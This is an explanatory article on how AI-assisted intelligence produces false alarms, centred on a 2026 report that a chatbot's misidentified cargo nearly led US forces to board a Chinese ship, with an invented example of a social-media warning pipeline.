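# False alarms from AI-assisted intelligence and the risk of escalation between states

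## What is a false alarm in intelligence, and where does AI come in?

A false alarm in intelligence is a warning of a threat that does not exist. For example, an analyst reports that a neighboring army is about to invade when it is only on exercise, or that a ship is carrying weapons parts when its cargo is something else. The opposite error is a missed attack, when nobody warns of a real threat. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. Both are much older than computers, but since 2017 the US military has given AI a growing share of the work that leads up to a warning, first sorting images and more recently writing reports. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an AI-assisted report brought US forces close to an operation against a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

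### From collection to decision

Warning intelligence means watching for signs that someone is preparing an attack and telling decision-makers in time. It is one branch of intelligence. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a kind of delegation, in which leaders rely on a service to observe and interpret on their behalf. A military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles, so a satellite photographs them and an analyst studies the photograph.

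Intelligence work has five stages: collection, filtering, analysis, written report and decision. Collectors bring in satellite and drone images, accounts from human sources, intercepted communications and electronic emissions (signals intelligence), and public material such as news, shipping records and social-media posts (open-source intelligence). This is far more than anyone can look at, so people or software have to filter it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview about Manson's book on military AI, Bateman and Manson (2026) recall five people staring at drone video all day and still missing a lot. Analysts interpret what gets through the filter and write a report that gives their confidence as high, moderate or low. A commander or minister then decides whether to mobilize, board a ship, strike or wait.

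Each link in the intelligence chain works with what the previous one passed on. The commander reads a written report and seldom sees the intercept behind it. Even the stated confidence level may not help much, because people outside the intelligence services often do not know how a moderate-confidence judgment differs from a high-confidence one (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*).

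Copple borrows a shorter version of the chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. It begins with an enemy action, which an intelligence service either observes or misses. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, the failure was in interpretation rather than collection. Army radar on Oahu picked up the Japanese aircraft about an hour before the attack, but the duty officer took them for American bombers flying in from the mainland, told the operators to disregard them, and did not radio the aircraft to check.

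Mahnken's chain mostly describes how a true warning gets lost. A false alarm passes through the same chain, but no enemy action sets it off. A wrong reading enters at some link, and the people further along treat it as they would a correct one. Only someone who goes back to the original material or looks for a second source is likely to catch it.

### Why fewer missed attacks tend to mean more false alarms

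An intelligence service cannot reduce both false alarms and missed threats just by changing how sensitive its warning system is. A kitchen smoke alarm has the same limit. At its most sensitive setting, it goes off for burnt toast. If the owner turns it down, toast no longer sets it off, but a cable smoldering behind the fridge will burn for longer before the alarm sounds. A better alarm, one that measures heat as well as smoke, could reduce both errors. With the existing alarm, changing the setting reduces one error but increases the other, and where real fires are very rare, catching more of them means accepting many more false alarms.

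Israel faced this choice before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal that simulated an invasion of Israel. According to Copple, this was partly to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops gather there. If Israel had called up its reserves every time, it would have had an expensive false alarm each year. It came to treat the exercises as routine, and in 1973 Egypt used the exercise as cover for its invasion. Israel ordered a partial call-up on the morning of the attack, at least two days later than its own plans required.

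Missed attacks also affect institutions more than false alarms do, since a false alarm that nobody acts on probably leads to no inquiry. After missing the 1973 attack, Israel set up a commission of inquiry, which called for more dissent within intelligence analysis. The country missed another attack in October 2023. Officials in its signals-intelligence service had seen Hamas's plan and, 14 months before the assault, dismissed it as "totally imaginative". An officer who remembers these failures has good reason to choose a more sensitive setting.

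A false alarm can also come from accurate facts. In May 2024 China held large exercises around Taiwan shortly after the inauguration of Taiwan's new president. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the episode to distinguish detecting activity from interpreting it. The ships and aircraft were real, but governments could not see whether they amounted to a political message, coercion or preparation for war. Anyone who had warned of an invasion that week would have raised a false alarm based on accurate sightings.

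### Three kinds of system that can raise a false alarm

AI now works at several links of the chain, and the systems differ in what they can get wrong.

| Kind of system | What it takes in | What it puts out | What a false alarm looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor system | Radar returns, satellite images, drone video | A label and a location, such as "missile" or "tank" | A friendly aircraft with the label "missile" |
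| Alerting service | Public posts, news, pictures, audio | A short alert about an event at a place | An alert about an attack, from posts on another subject |
| Language model | Questions, documents, database records | Sentences, up to a complete report | A fluent account of a troop movement that no source mentions |

The best-known sensor system in service is the American Maven Smart System, which began in 2017 as Project Maven, software that picked out objects in drone video. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) describes the current system as a platform for analyzing and fusing sensor data to detect objects in real time. According to Bateman and Manson, every US combatant command has it, and it takes in about 179 data feeds. Software of this kind learns to label objects from past images and does worse when the scene changes. When Russia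 invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks, and the teams using them had to gather new satellite images and retrain them overnight. For missile warning, the Pentagon's AI software is still only planned. *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes a call for proposals.

Alerting services monitor the public internet. Dataminr, a leading supplier, draws on more than a million public sources in over 150 languages, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Dataminr Launches AI-Powered Cyber Defense Tools*. The company says its product for government provides early warnings and context on breaking events (Dataminr and Carahsoft, *Dataminr Solutions Now Available in AWS Marketplace Through Carahsoft*, 2026). In August 2026 the Pentagon awarded Dataminr a $318 million contract, whose stated purposes include "indications and warnings",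 the intelligence profession's term for warning intelligence (Harper, *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology*, 2026). An officer might learn from such an alert that people are posting about an explosion in a port, but would still have to work out who caused it and whether anything will follow.

A large language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes documents by predicting likely words. Early users included members of a US Marine unit at sea in the Pacific, who tried generative AI for their job of sorting foreign intelligence and telling their superiors about local threats, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. By April 2026 the CIA had produced its first intelligence report with no human involvement in the writing. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all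 the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). These assistants are meant to draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, while people keep the important decisions, as The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* explains. Much of the appeal is speed. A Pentagon team's tool for officials guarding the 2026 World Cup cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

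If a sensor system mislabels an object, a person can normally look at it again on the screen. An analyst can usually open the posts behind an alert. But a language model can produce a sentence that has no basis in its sources and looks just like the true ones around it.

In practice, these systems also supply data to one another, so an error in one can enter the next as data. The Maven Smart System, for example, takes in signals intelligence and authorized open-source feeds as well as video. Manson reports that language models now speed up the work done with it, though they do not find the targets.

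### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy and GenAI.mil

In a memorandum of January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). One of the seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for battle management and decision support. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and a benchmark for the objectivity of models, but no specific measure of how often a system raises a false alarm.

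Another of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, is a website that gives the department's roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, approved for sensitive but unclassified information, as Joint Base San Antonio announced. The site added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Officials have given inconsistent figures for how many people use it. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said on September 22, 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the site and that about half a million were using generative AI practically every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. A site cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had in total, so one figure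 was out of date or the officials were counting different things. Both figures are far above the roughly 80,000 people in the department who used generative AI before.

These figures measure adoption and are only weak evidence of how much AI is used for warning. Harper says the site helps with back-office functions and other tasks, and most of its users have presumably never written an intelligence report. But the department plans to extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks, according to Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. There is less public evidence from other countries. Semafor notes that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, and RSIS cites trials by Australia, Britain and the United States that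 same year and a Singaporean military command with its own AI center.

### Four causes of a false warning

Invented content, misread genuine content, outdated data and deliberate deception can each cause a report to describe a threat that does not exist.

Language models can hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy group, told Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield* that such unreliable output made her doubt whether the models could succeed in any military setting.

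People can misread evidence without AI. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after its crew mistook friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reconstructs the episode from the Navy's investigation. The crew had detected real objects but misjudged what they were. A language model makes the same sort of mistake with text when it treats an old rumor or a line from a film as news of a mobilization.

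During the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike hit a school. Preliminary findings, reported by CNN and relayed by Military Times, suggest that US Central Command took the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the building. This was a targeting error, not a false alarm, but outdated records can mislead a warning system in the same way.

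States have long used deception against each other's intelligence services, mostly to hide attacks. Japan sent out false radio traffic in 1941 to hide the movement of its carriers. Egypt announced the release of 20,000 reservists days before it attacked in 1973. To cause a false alarm, a deceiver has to plant signs of an attack that nobody intends, which is easier to do in a social-media feed than on a radar screen.

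Invention and misreading are the main concern here. Intelligence services dealt with outdated files and enemy deception long before they had AI, and they know the remedies, such as dating every record and vetting every source, even when they apply them badly. Language models have made invention a routine hazard, and misreading becomes a different problem when one system processes millions of posts in languages its users do not know. The two can be hard to tell apart afterward. If a model reports an armored brigade at a border crossing, it may have invented the brigade or garbled a genuine document. An investigator can determine which only from the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it.

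## How did an AI-assisted report nearly send US forces onto a Chinese ship?

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo, which it misidentified, and had then used AI again to write the report. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before an operation to intercept the ship, when armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air.

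Nearly all of this account comes from one article, which Lillis and Cohen published for CNN on September 18, 2026. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints several of its paragraphs, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells much of the rest. CNN's four anonymous sources all described plans to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding party. One of those two and one other source described the aircraft. A single person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian retelling, reports that CNN got no answer to its requests for comment from the Pentagon or from US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence came from.

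### How the error got into the report

The analyst's question was about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. Hindustan Times traces that reporting to Special Operations Command Pacific, and the analyst may never have seen the manifest itself. The easiest check at this point would have been to find the line that described the cargo and ask the command's staff in Hawaii how they got it. If the line named a piece of equipment, a specialist in nuclear technology could have advised on its purpose, which is often not obvious from the name. Vacuum pumps, for example, can be used to enrich uranium or to freeze-dry coffee.

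The chatbot then combined open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence from government holdings, and its answer was that the ship carried components for nuclear weapons. The contents of those sources are not publicly known. Analysts routinely combine sources, and two that separately describe the same cargo are better evidence than one, but a language model can also join true statements that have nothing to do with the cargo. Suppose an intercept mentions the ship's owner, and an old news story mentions that the owner once sold machinery to Iran. A chatbot could turn these into a confident sentence about what is in the hold, and the two kinds of intelligence would seem to agree. To catch such an error, the analyst would have had to read each intercept and article for words that supported the finding.

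Next, the analyst used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The format made a chatbot's answer look like any other report, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Drafting the report with AI did not verify the finding. A model told to write up a false statement will usually do so, and it may leave out a qualifier such as "possibly". A human reviewer with the original material could have compared the draft against it line by line. Hindustan Times' retelling has the analyst sending the report out and does not mention a reviewer, though one may have approved it.

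Once the report was in circulation, its readers could have asked for independent corroboration, meaning evidence that did not rest on the same original material. A photograph of the ship being loaded might have provided it, or another agency's own file on the company that shipped the goods. A second unit repeating the report would have added no evidence, though hearing the claim twice might well have made an officer surer of it. Special Operations Command Pacific was well placed to object because it knew what its own reporting on the manifest contained. Retellings of CNN's account do not mention whether anyone at the command compared the finished report with that reporting.

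### The planned boarding and the late check

The military planned to intercept the ship based on the report. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and learned that an analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. It seems that either the report did not disclose the use of AI or the people planning the operation missed the disclosure. A clear label might have prompted someone to check the report earlier.

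Judging the episode depends partly on who these officials were and why they checked the report. Planners normally review the intelligence behind an operation before they start it. If such a review caught the error, a military safeguard worked, though very late, but the military was lucky if an officer just happened to be curious about an odd phrase. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with the discovery, while Slashdot's excerpt from CNN calls them only "officials" and doesn't explain why they checked.

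It is also hard to divide the blame between the analyst and the software. The analyst misidentified the cargo according to the summary line of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), while in CNN's wording the chatbot did. Both fit the events, because the chatbot produced the wrong answer and the analyst passed it on as a finding. People have misjudged cargo without AI, and this analyst might have reached the same conclusion alone from the same material. But that would have required reading the material, whereas with a chatbot the analyst could get a finding without reading it.

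### What is still unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to Zee News' *AI-generated intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*. Without knowing the cargo, an outsider cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the item in the report or misread a genuine entry, for example by mistaking industrial valves for centrifuge parts. According to Știrile ProTV, one of CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, but people often use that word for any false output.

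The text of the analyst's prompt is also missing. A model may list several uses for a piece of equipment when asked what it is for, but it is more likely to focus on nuclear weapons when asked whether the equipment could belong to a nuclear weapons program. An analyst could easily have asked the second question during a war that Washington was fighting over Iran's nuclear ambitions, but there is no evidence of how this analyst worded the prompt.

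CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not matter much for accuracy, since a former senior US official told CNN that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". It matters more for how the secret intercepts reached the chatbot, which news outlets describe differently. Hindustan Times and Zee News both say the chatbot combined public material with intercepts in government holdings, which could mean that it had access to a classified database and searched it. The Indian Express reports instead that the analyst fed the classified material in. In that case, the analyst at least chose the documents and had a chance to read them. But if the tool was an ordinary public chatbot, the analyst also put secrets on a company's servers, which would be a serious security breach.

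Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists some candidates for the tool, including Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, which the military reportedly gained the right to use in February. But these are only products the Pentagon had bought or was buying. The Pentagon's classified-network agreements date from May 1, according to a footnote in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. CNN dates the ship episode only to "this spring", so it may have happened before those agreements existed. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) cautions that Grok's involvement has not been established.

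Retellings also differ about where the analyst worked. CNN refers to "a special operations command analyst", in lower case, and connects Special Operations Command Pacific only with the reporting on the manifest. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) puts the analyst in the Pacific command. Zee News names US Special Operations Command, the parent organization. If the analyst did work for the Pacific command in Hawaii, the people who knew most about the manifest may have been in the same building.

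Some retellings also make small errors about CNN's sources that make the evidence look stronger than it is. Zee News attributes the report of a boarding party to two sources and the report of aircraft to "two others", which implies four sources when CNN had three. The Indian Express attributes "entirely false" to one source and "almost started a war" to another, but both quotes came from the same person.

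It is also unclear how often this happens. One of CNN's sources said that the ship was not an isolated case and that other hallucinations had turned up in the intelligence community since AI tools spread through the government. Zee News repeats this and adds that several US officials complained that different parts of the government use different systems under different safety standards, with no common rule for verifying their output. Some older intelligence officials who generally support AI told CNN that it puts analysts under pressure to publish faster. These claims are plausible, but they come without a count or a second example.

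### Congress and the school in Minab

Within days, three Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general (the government's internal watchdogs) unrestricted access to investigate, Gulf News reports. They also wanted the investigators to find out whether the military had kept other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting from the public. The senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, are the top Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defense spending subcommittee, respectively. Reed's office announced the letter on September 21, according to Targeted News Service.

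The senators cited "a public report" and wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", so their letter doesn't independently confirm the ship episode. They may know more from classified briefings, but the letter contains no sign of it. They also wrote that Special Operations Command Pacific had disseminated the false intelligence, while CNN reported that the analyst sent it out, without clearly identifying the analyst's command.

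More broadly, they complained that the administration had put speed ahead of control. They criticized it for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security, and for treating rules as obstacles in its defense strategy. They wanted professional standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No intelligence service has ever kept all human errors out of its reports, so this is better read as an aim than as a requirement an agency could meet.

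Coons and Reed had introduced a bill on safeguards for military AI in June, before CNN's story appeared. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Pentagon's treatment of AI companies that had set limits on the use of their technology. In late October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, brought up the ship in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about chatbots in the White House. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11 and for information on past incidents involving chatbots. The Korea Times quotes no White House answer about the ship, only an official's assurance to Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires.

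Both letters mention the ship alongside the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28. The strike killed 156 people, according to *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, and Wilkinson puts the number of children at 123. A United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime there. Unlike the error on the ship, the main error in Minab was in the outdated intelligence behind the coordinates, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings reported in Military Times. That intelligence was wrong whether or not any software read it. The role of AI is less certain. The Common Dreams column cites a Bloomberg report that overreliance on the Maven system was a major factor, because planners were racing to identify about 1,000 targets and had little time to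 check them. The Korea Times treats this as an allegation. When Military Times published its account, officials had not explained whether a human verified the target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. A recent look at the building would have exposed the error in Minab, while exposing the one on the ship required someone to go back to the manifest.

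### Did the report "almost start a war"?

The best-known interpretation of the ship episode was published in the Guardian on October 1 by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, both longtime critics of the AI industry. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes it at length. At the time, politicians and newspapers were arguing about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had set off the debate by resigning from the AI company Anthropic, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of extinction in the next decade at more than 10 percent.

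Gebru and Bender think this debate is about the wrong danger. They consider superintelligent machines fictional and say the actual threat comes from governments that rely on error-prone systems because manufacturers market them as close to superintelligent. Their example is the ship incident, in which people believed a chatbot's wrong answer. The incident didn't require a system to escape human control or pursue its own goal.

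The episode supports that part of the argument well. It does not help settle whether more capable systems could be dangerous in other ways, since unreliable AI and powerful AI could both be dangerous. Gebru and Bender also complain that the near miss did not prompt lawmakers to call for regulation as the talk of extinction had. This is partly fair. The senators had written their letter ten days earlier, but they were asking for an investigation, and the bill from Coons and Reed predated the news. Gebru and Bender were more careful than many who retold CNN's story, noting that no other major outlet had verified it when they wrote.

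They are less careful about the risk of war, writing that a skirmish over the ship could quickly have become a third world war and, in their headline, that the error nearly sparked one. CNN wrote more mildly that any US operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". Engadget reported that the military nearly attacked the ship, whereas CNN described a plan to board it. A boarding party normally tries to search or seize a ship with as little shooting as possible, though it is armed and people can die.

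Officials stopped the operation before the boarding. For the report to cause a war, the boarding would have had to go ahead, and either the crew would have had to resist or Beijing would have had to treat the boarding itself as an attack. China would then have had to respond with force instead of a protest, and the United States would have had to fight back instead of admitting a mistake. CNN's sources describe only preparations for the boarding. The longest retellings include no reaction from Beijing and no information about whether the crew noticed the aircraft.

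Some of the missing facts affect how risky a boarding would have been. "Chinese ship" could mean that the ship flew the Chinese flag or only that a Chinese company owned it. On the high seas, a merchant ship is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. If this ship flew the Chinese flag, boarding it without permission would have been a direct challenge to China. If a Chinese company owned it but had registered it in Panama, as is common in shipping, the United States could have asked Panama for consent, and China would have had a weaker claim.

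There is a precedent from 1993 that did not involve AI. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port with American experts present, and the inspectors did not find the chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologize, but neither side fired a shot.

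The Yinhe case suggests that war over the 2026 ship was less likely than the headlines imply, but it is only one case, and the circumstances were calmer. In 1993 the two governments had weeks to negotiate. In 2026 the United States was already fighting in the region, its forces were about to board the ship, and China's navy was far stronger than it had been in 1993. Someone could have been killed before either government understood what the other was doing. A serious diplomatic crisis was still more likely than war, and the United States would have had to explain why it had sent armed men onto a Chinese ship to look for something that was not there.

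## How can a model read unrelated posts as a sign of attack?

A warning system that monitors social media can raise a false alarm even if every post it collects is genuine, because it can combine posts on different subjects into a threat that none of their authors had in mind. Usually, lightweight software selects a small share of the posts, other software scores and counts them, and a language model writes a report on what is left. Each step can add an error, and some steps also discard posts that would have explained the others.

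### An invented example: one evening in Port Sorrel

The town, system and figures in this example are invented, but the techniques are common. Port Sorrel has a naval base and faces a rival state across a strait. On a Wednesday evening, three unrelated things happen there. Fans of a science-fiction film opening on Friday post its slogan, "the invasion starts Friday". The town holds its harbor festival, and residents near the base share videos of the fireworks. A solar storm disturbs satellite navigation across the continent, and drivers complain that they have lost GPS.

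An intelligence service runs a system that looks for signs of an attack on the base. Between eight and nine o'clock it collects 50,000 public posts from the region, and these are the numbers that remain after each step:

| Step | Film | Fireworks | GPS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or similarity filter | 700 | 400 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Threat scoring | 150 | 280 | 70 | 500 |
| Grouping around the base | 38 | 280 | 12 | 330 |

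Between scoring and grouping, another program compares the number of posts, 500, with the usual number and detects a sudden rise. A language model then receives the last 330 posts and writes: "Explosions near the naval base, GPS interference and public references to an invasion on Friday are consistent with coordinated preparations for an attack."

### Filtering loses the context

The simplest filter keeps any post that contains a word from a list, such as "invasion", "explosion" or "GPS". A more flexible similarity filter turns each post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar wording or subjects get similar lists. It then compares the post's list with that of a reference sentence such as "troops will invade on Friday". The usual measure treats the two lists as arrows *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),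 which is close to 1 when the arrows point almost the same way. A post about a film that says only "The invasion starts Friday" would probably score high, because it shares most of its content with the reference sentence and does not mention the film.

Both filters judge one post at a time, so they miss the conversation around it. A reply such as "got my popcorn ready" would explain the slogan, but the filter drops it because it contains no alarming word. A large current model that saw the slogan next to the film's poster would probably recognize an advertisement. But running such a model on every post costs far more than matching words, so a service has good reason to run the cheaper filter first.

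Irony is hard for software to detect even when it has the whole post. *The Register Gap* (2026), a paper on public debate in Nigeria, reports that on a test called SarcasmBench, GPT-4 detected sarcasm less well than smaller models trained for the job, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning could make the results worse. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are probably better. But Nigerians can mark sarcasm by switching from standard English into Pidgin, and tests built from English-only posts don't cover that cue.

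A model can also mistake a joke article for a factual one. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which summarizes search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*).

### Threat scores and spurious correlation

The scoring program gives each post a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the posts that score above a threshold. It learned to score posts from old ones that people had labeled threatening or harmless. Training gives weight to any feature that helps separate the two groups, even if it has nothing to do with an attack. If most of the threatening examples came from one war zone, local slang could raise a post's score. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that links two things in past data although neither is evidence of the other.

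Google Flu Trends is an example from public health. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from Google searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two longer. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points to find the best matches. With so many terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by accident. Searches about high-school basketball matched well because basketball and flu have the same season.

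The engineers removed the basketball terms by hand, but they could only remove terms that looked odd. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) called the first version of the system "part flu detector, part winter detector". It missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which broke out outside the usual season.

A revised version made the opposite error, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Even a forecast from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate. Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine caused the overestimates. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and by early 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, so searches about flu could rise even when flu did not.

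The search data still had some value. When the researchers combined them with older CDC figures, the average error was about half that of Google's system alone and a quarter lower than with the CDC figures alone. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other scientists, the same team wrote that these problems are not inherent in big-data research.

The problem is harder for a system that warns of attacks. Google's engineers could see when they were wrong because the CDC publishes new figures every week. Attacks on naval bases are so rare that a developer may have only a handful of real examples to learn from, and many features will match so few examples by accident.

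### When conditions change after training

A model can also make mistakes when a pattern it learned no longer holds. Suppose the scoring program learned from posts written during a war, when the authorities had banned fireworks and nearly every video of flashes over a harbor showed shelling. It would give a high score to a video of festival fireworks, though such scores were correct during the war. Statisticians call this distribution shift. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also lists it among the causes of error in language models.

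A model's accuracy in classifying conflict events can vary from place to place. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested four small general-purpose models on 1,000 event descriptions each from Nigeria and Cameroon. The models sorted the events into six categories, such as battle, protest and violence against civilians. Their answers matched ACLED, a database of political violence whose staff check each entry in several stages, 62 to 79 percent of the time, and all four models did worse on Cameroon. One model, Gemma, labeled up to 18 percent of battles as violence against civilians. Adding a loaded phrase to a description changed up to 67 percent of the answers for Cameroon and 34 percent for Nigeria.

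Muki and Owolabi also trained two models on 81,104 African conflict events. These models got 94 to 97 percent right and hardly reacted to loaded phrases, so suitable training material helps a great deal. But they had an advantage, because the test used text from the same database, written in the same style. Every description also covered a real event that a researcher had judged worth recording, so the test does not measure whether a model can tell a battle from a film.

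A model may also misread a video by relying on the wrong part of the picture. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that the image-reading models it tested often treated irrelevant objects as supporting evidence. Models trained to reason at length generally mentioned such objects more often than the versions they were built from, especially in wrong answers. In Port Sorrel, a gray warship behind the fireworks could raise the threat score even though it is moored there every night.

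### A sudden rise made of copies

Some posts get a high score even on a quiet evening, so the system looks for a sudden rise in their number before it raises an alert. On an ordinary Wednesday, 20 posts an hour pass the scoring step, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 6. The program subtracts the usual number from the current 500 and divides by the standard deviation: z = (500 − 20) / 6 = 80. Many such systems would raise an alert at a z of 3 or 4.

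The high z-score correctly shows that something has changed from an ordinary Wednesday. It doesn't show what changed, because a festival and a bombardment could produce the same score.

The calculation also overcounts events. Nearly all of the 280 fireworks posts are copies of four videos of one display, and the 150 film posts repeat a slogan that a studio paid to spread. Software can easily remove exact copies, but when people crop a video, add a caption or translate it, the system may count each version as a separate event and make weak evidence look strong.

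Adding more posts does not correct an error that they all share. *SURGE* (2026), a collection of social-media posts about news events, uses a language model to label each post as positive, neutral or negative, without allowing for sarcasm or irony. *SURGE* cautions that pooling tens or hundreds of posts smooths out random mistakes in the labels but not systematic ones. If the scoring program mistakes one fan's slogan for a threat, it will probably do the same with the other 149.

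The amount of information about something can also sway a language model's judgment of it. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), about 100 people and nine models read 39 statements about two imaginary communities of animals, then chose a teammate from one of them. One community had twice as many statements as the other, but the ratio of good deeds to bad was the same in both. People picked the community with fewer statements 46 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so only 12 percent of the time. When both communities had the same number of statements, GPT-5.2's figure rose to 41 percent. The effect depends on the task, though. In a similar test about investing in companies, GPT-5.2 chose the one with less coverage slightly more often than people did.

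### Grouping by place and time

A rise across a whole region could have many causes, so the system next looks for posts that are close together. It finds 330 from within 15 kilometers of the base in the same hour and sets the other 170 aside, since an attack on the base should show up nearby. Those 170 include 58 complaints about GPS and 112 repetitions of the slogan from places that have no base. A jammer usually affects a limited area, while a solar storm can affect a continent, so the discarded complaints from 400 kilometers away would have pointed to the storm.

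The locations assigned to posts are often guesses. Few posts carry exact coordinates, so software infers the place from the text or the user's profile. If someone on another continent shares a video captioned "Port Sorrel tonight", the software may count them as a local witness.

Closeness is also poor evidence of a connection when a system watches many places. Suppose it covers 500 ports and bases, and each has fireworks on five evenings a year, on varying dates. On an evening when the film's slogan and the solar storm reach all 500, about seven will also have fireworks (500 × 5/365 ≈ 6.8). An officer who looked only at Port Sorrel would find the combination striking, although it would almost certainly occur somewhere among the 500 by chance.

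### How the summary gets a common cause

The language model receives the 330 posts with a standing instruction: "Summarize the evidence that hostile forces are preparing to attack the base." Most of its answer is based on the posts. Residents did share videos of explosions, though these showed a firework. Drivers did lose GPS, and people did write about an invasion on Friday. But no post supports the word "coordinated", and the model itself added the connection between the events.

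Mai and colleagues tested this tendency with two short stories. In one, the reader is an administrator due for promotion. The day before the decision, the boss and a coworker exchange far more emails than usual, and the reader then does not get the promotion. In the other, the owners of three construction companies bring their families to the same guesthouse, and all three companies later raise their prices. People and models rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 for "uncertain". The average was 4.34 for people, 5.54 for GPT-5, 5.89 for GPT-4o and 6.24 for GPT-5.2.

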